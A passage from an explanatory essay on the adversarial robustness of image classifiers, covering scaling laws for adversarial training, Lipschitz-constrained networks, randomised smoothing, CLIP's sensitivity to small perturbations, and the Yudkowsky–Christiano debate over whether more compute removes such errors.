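N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

For good synthetic images, the fitted exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for training set size. With ten times as much computation, the network should therefore be about three times as large and the training set about 3.3 times as large.

By this rule, earlier record holders were too large for their training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the rule by training a 79-million-parameter network on more images, using the same total computation as the previous record holder in the table above, which has 267 million parameters. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. A larger run, with 500 million training samples, produced the current record of 73.71%.

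The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and it depends on image quality. It was estimated at 0.56 for one of the best generators tested, which had an FID of 1.76, and at 0.48 for perfect images. With perfect images, the predicted loss at 10^25 arithmetic operations was 0.53, which is lower than the existing generator could achieve with unlimited computation. Better images should therefore help more than computation alone.

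Even with perfect images, the fitted trend levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their record network took somewhat more than 10^21 operations, so the estimate extends the trend almost nine orders of magnitude beyond any network they trained. A second formula, which fitted the data about as well, gave a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48. The estimate shows that the 2024 method improves very slowly, but the exact number of operations is unreliable.

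People also score about 90% on the same attacked images, which may independently explain the 90% ceiling. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the images that no longer fitted their labels, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. It still failed on about a fifth of the remaining images, which people could reasonably be expected to recognise.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

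Adversarial training makes a network smooth only in the regions its attacks search. Another approach is to build smoothness into the network, as Prach and Lampert did by limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A change to the image can then never grow as it passes through the network. Brau and colleagues emphasise that the resulting guarantee takes little computation, since it requires a single run of the network and no search.

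In principle, a network under this restriction could still be accurate, because a guaranteed L2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2, while two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart. But training one of Prach and Lampert's designs for certified accuracy lowered its ordinary accuracy by more than 16 points, and the best certified accuracy they cite is 78.1%.

These guarantees cover much smaller changes than the leaderboards test. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 size of up to 1.74, about twelve times the 36/255 that the guarantees cover. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020, trained by a different method, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so only 0.4% of the images were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. However, its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 44.73%.

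Networks of this kind long performed poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) enlarges them to a billion parameters and reports that performance keeps improving with size. It trains separate networks for L2 radii of 36/255 and 1 because the settings that suit one do not suit the other. A billion parameters is far below the 28 billion that Bubeck and Sellke suggested for a smooth fit to ImageNet, so this result neither confirms nor refutes their estimate.

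### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a smoother one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose a label wins with probability p above one half. The image can then move by any L2 distance below

σ · Φ^(−1)(p)

without losing that label, where Φ is again the normal distribution function.

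Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance from noisy images to errors, and both uses rest on the same fact. Among all regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary loses probability fastest when the image moves. Moving the image a distance r straight towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below the stated radius. This holds however irregular the classifier is, because averaging removes the irregularities.

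However, the network has to recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, a guaranteed radius of 1 requires the network to label 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly. In an image with 150,528 values, that noise has a length of about 194, more than the typical distance between two photographs. Ford and colleagues found that even much weaker noise is difficult for a network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

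The method is also slow because it has to estimate p from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, the largest that many copies can guarantee at that confidence. However, Prach and Lampert estimate that smoothed classifiers keep improving well as training data grows, unlike networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant and a fixed size.

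### Image-and-text models

Models trained on captioned images are a test of whether more data alone is enough. OpenAI's original CLIP models learned from 400 million images, and some later versions from as many as 5 billion, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In the earlier count of cells, this extra data only raises the number of directions for which images could occupy every cell from 23 to 28 with 400 million images and to 32 with 5 billion, which is still short of the estimate for ImageNet.

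CLIP remains extremely sensitive. In the 2026 resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks on CLIP with ordinary training succeeded on 90% of correctly labelled pictures of vegetable seeds at 400 by 400 pixels. The mean squared distortion was equal to that of changing one in every 89 pixel values by a single brightness level. The noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues found for CLIP, also in 2026, also suggest this sensitivity.

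Other networks without robust training do no better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many designs and training methods, reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all such networks below 10% accuracy. Its main results use a milder attack because AutoAttack left too little difference between networks to measure.

Larger systems that combine vision with a language model also have weaknesses. GPT-4 correctly classified only 44% of the images that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, about 20 percentage points less than people did. Nobody had designed those images to fool GPT-4, so this result understates what a direct attack could do. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work that found systematic weaknesses in how agents built on such models locate things in an image and use tools.

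More data and larger networks have not removed classifiers' sensitivity to small image changes when the training objective stayed the same. The explanations based on unconstrained directions and faint patterns predict this. It is also consistent with a shortage of training images, since even 5 billion are few compared with the number that explanation requires.

### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano

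*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano that evidence since 2018 lets us partly judge. Yudkowsky used "squiggles" to mean places where a learned function goes wrong on inputs that look typical, and wrote that adding "bounded in-universe amounts" of computing power would not remove them. He also predicted that nobody would have a competitive method without squiggles by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence.

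Christiano thought that labelling all perturbed images correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than labelling most natural images correctly. But he thought adversarial training would probably succeed with a large enough network and enough data.

Christiano was right that more capacity and data would help. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and more images have steadily improved adversarial training, and the fitted trend levels off at about human accuracy. We would expect this if training could eventually remove nearly all the errors that people do not make. He set no limit on how much capacity and data would be enough, so needing very large amounts of them does not contradict him.

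Yudkowsky set a limit on what computing power alone could achieve, and so far his prediction has held. Eight years later, the best network still fails on more than a quarter of tiny CIFAR-10 images under changes of 8/255, and closing the gap with the same method is estimated to need far more computing power than is feasible. The largest models, which do not use adversarial training for images, are as fragile as ever. The strongest evidence against his pessimism is that much of the progress came from better training images rather than from computing power, and a better method could greatly reduce the computing power needed. Such a method would not refute his claim, though, because the claim was only about computing power.

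In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis tentatively favoured Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that perturbations designed to fool a robust network also changed what people saw. Davis took this as a clue that faint patterns and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better and perhaps more expensive training can remove them.

That experiment shows that adversarial training can make a network's errors more like people's. But the perturbations came from attacks on the network, so the experiment shows that some directions that affect the network's classifications also affect people's, not that their class boundaries are in the same places. Reznik and colleagues tested the boundaries more directly. On the pictures that their four robust networks classified differently, none of the networks matched people's answers more often than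 chance. All four had been trained against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, and two are on the RobustBench leaderboard.

A commenter on Davis's essay raised a related objection. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes and the correct label for every changed image. Both are easy to supply for small pixel changes, because the label almost always stays the same. For larger changes, somebody would have to provide new labels, and the poor results in artificial fog show that training on one kind of change can help little with another. Even a network with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would therefore confirm Christiano's guess only for small perturbations.
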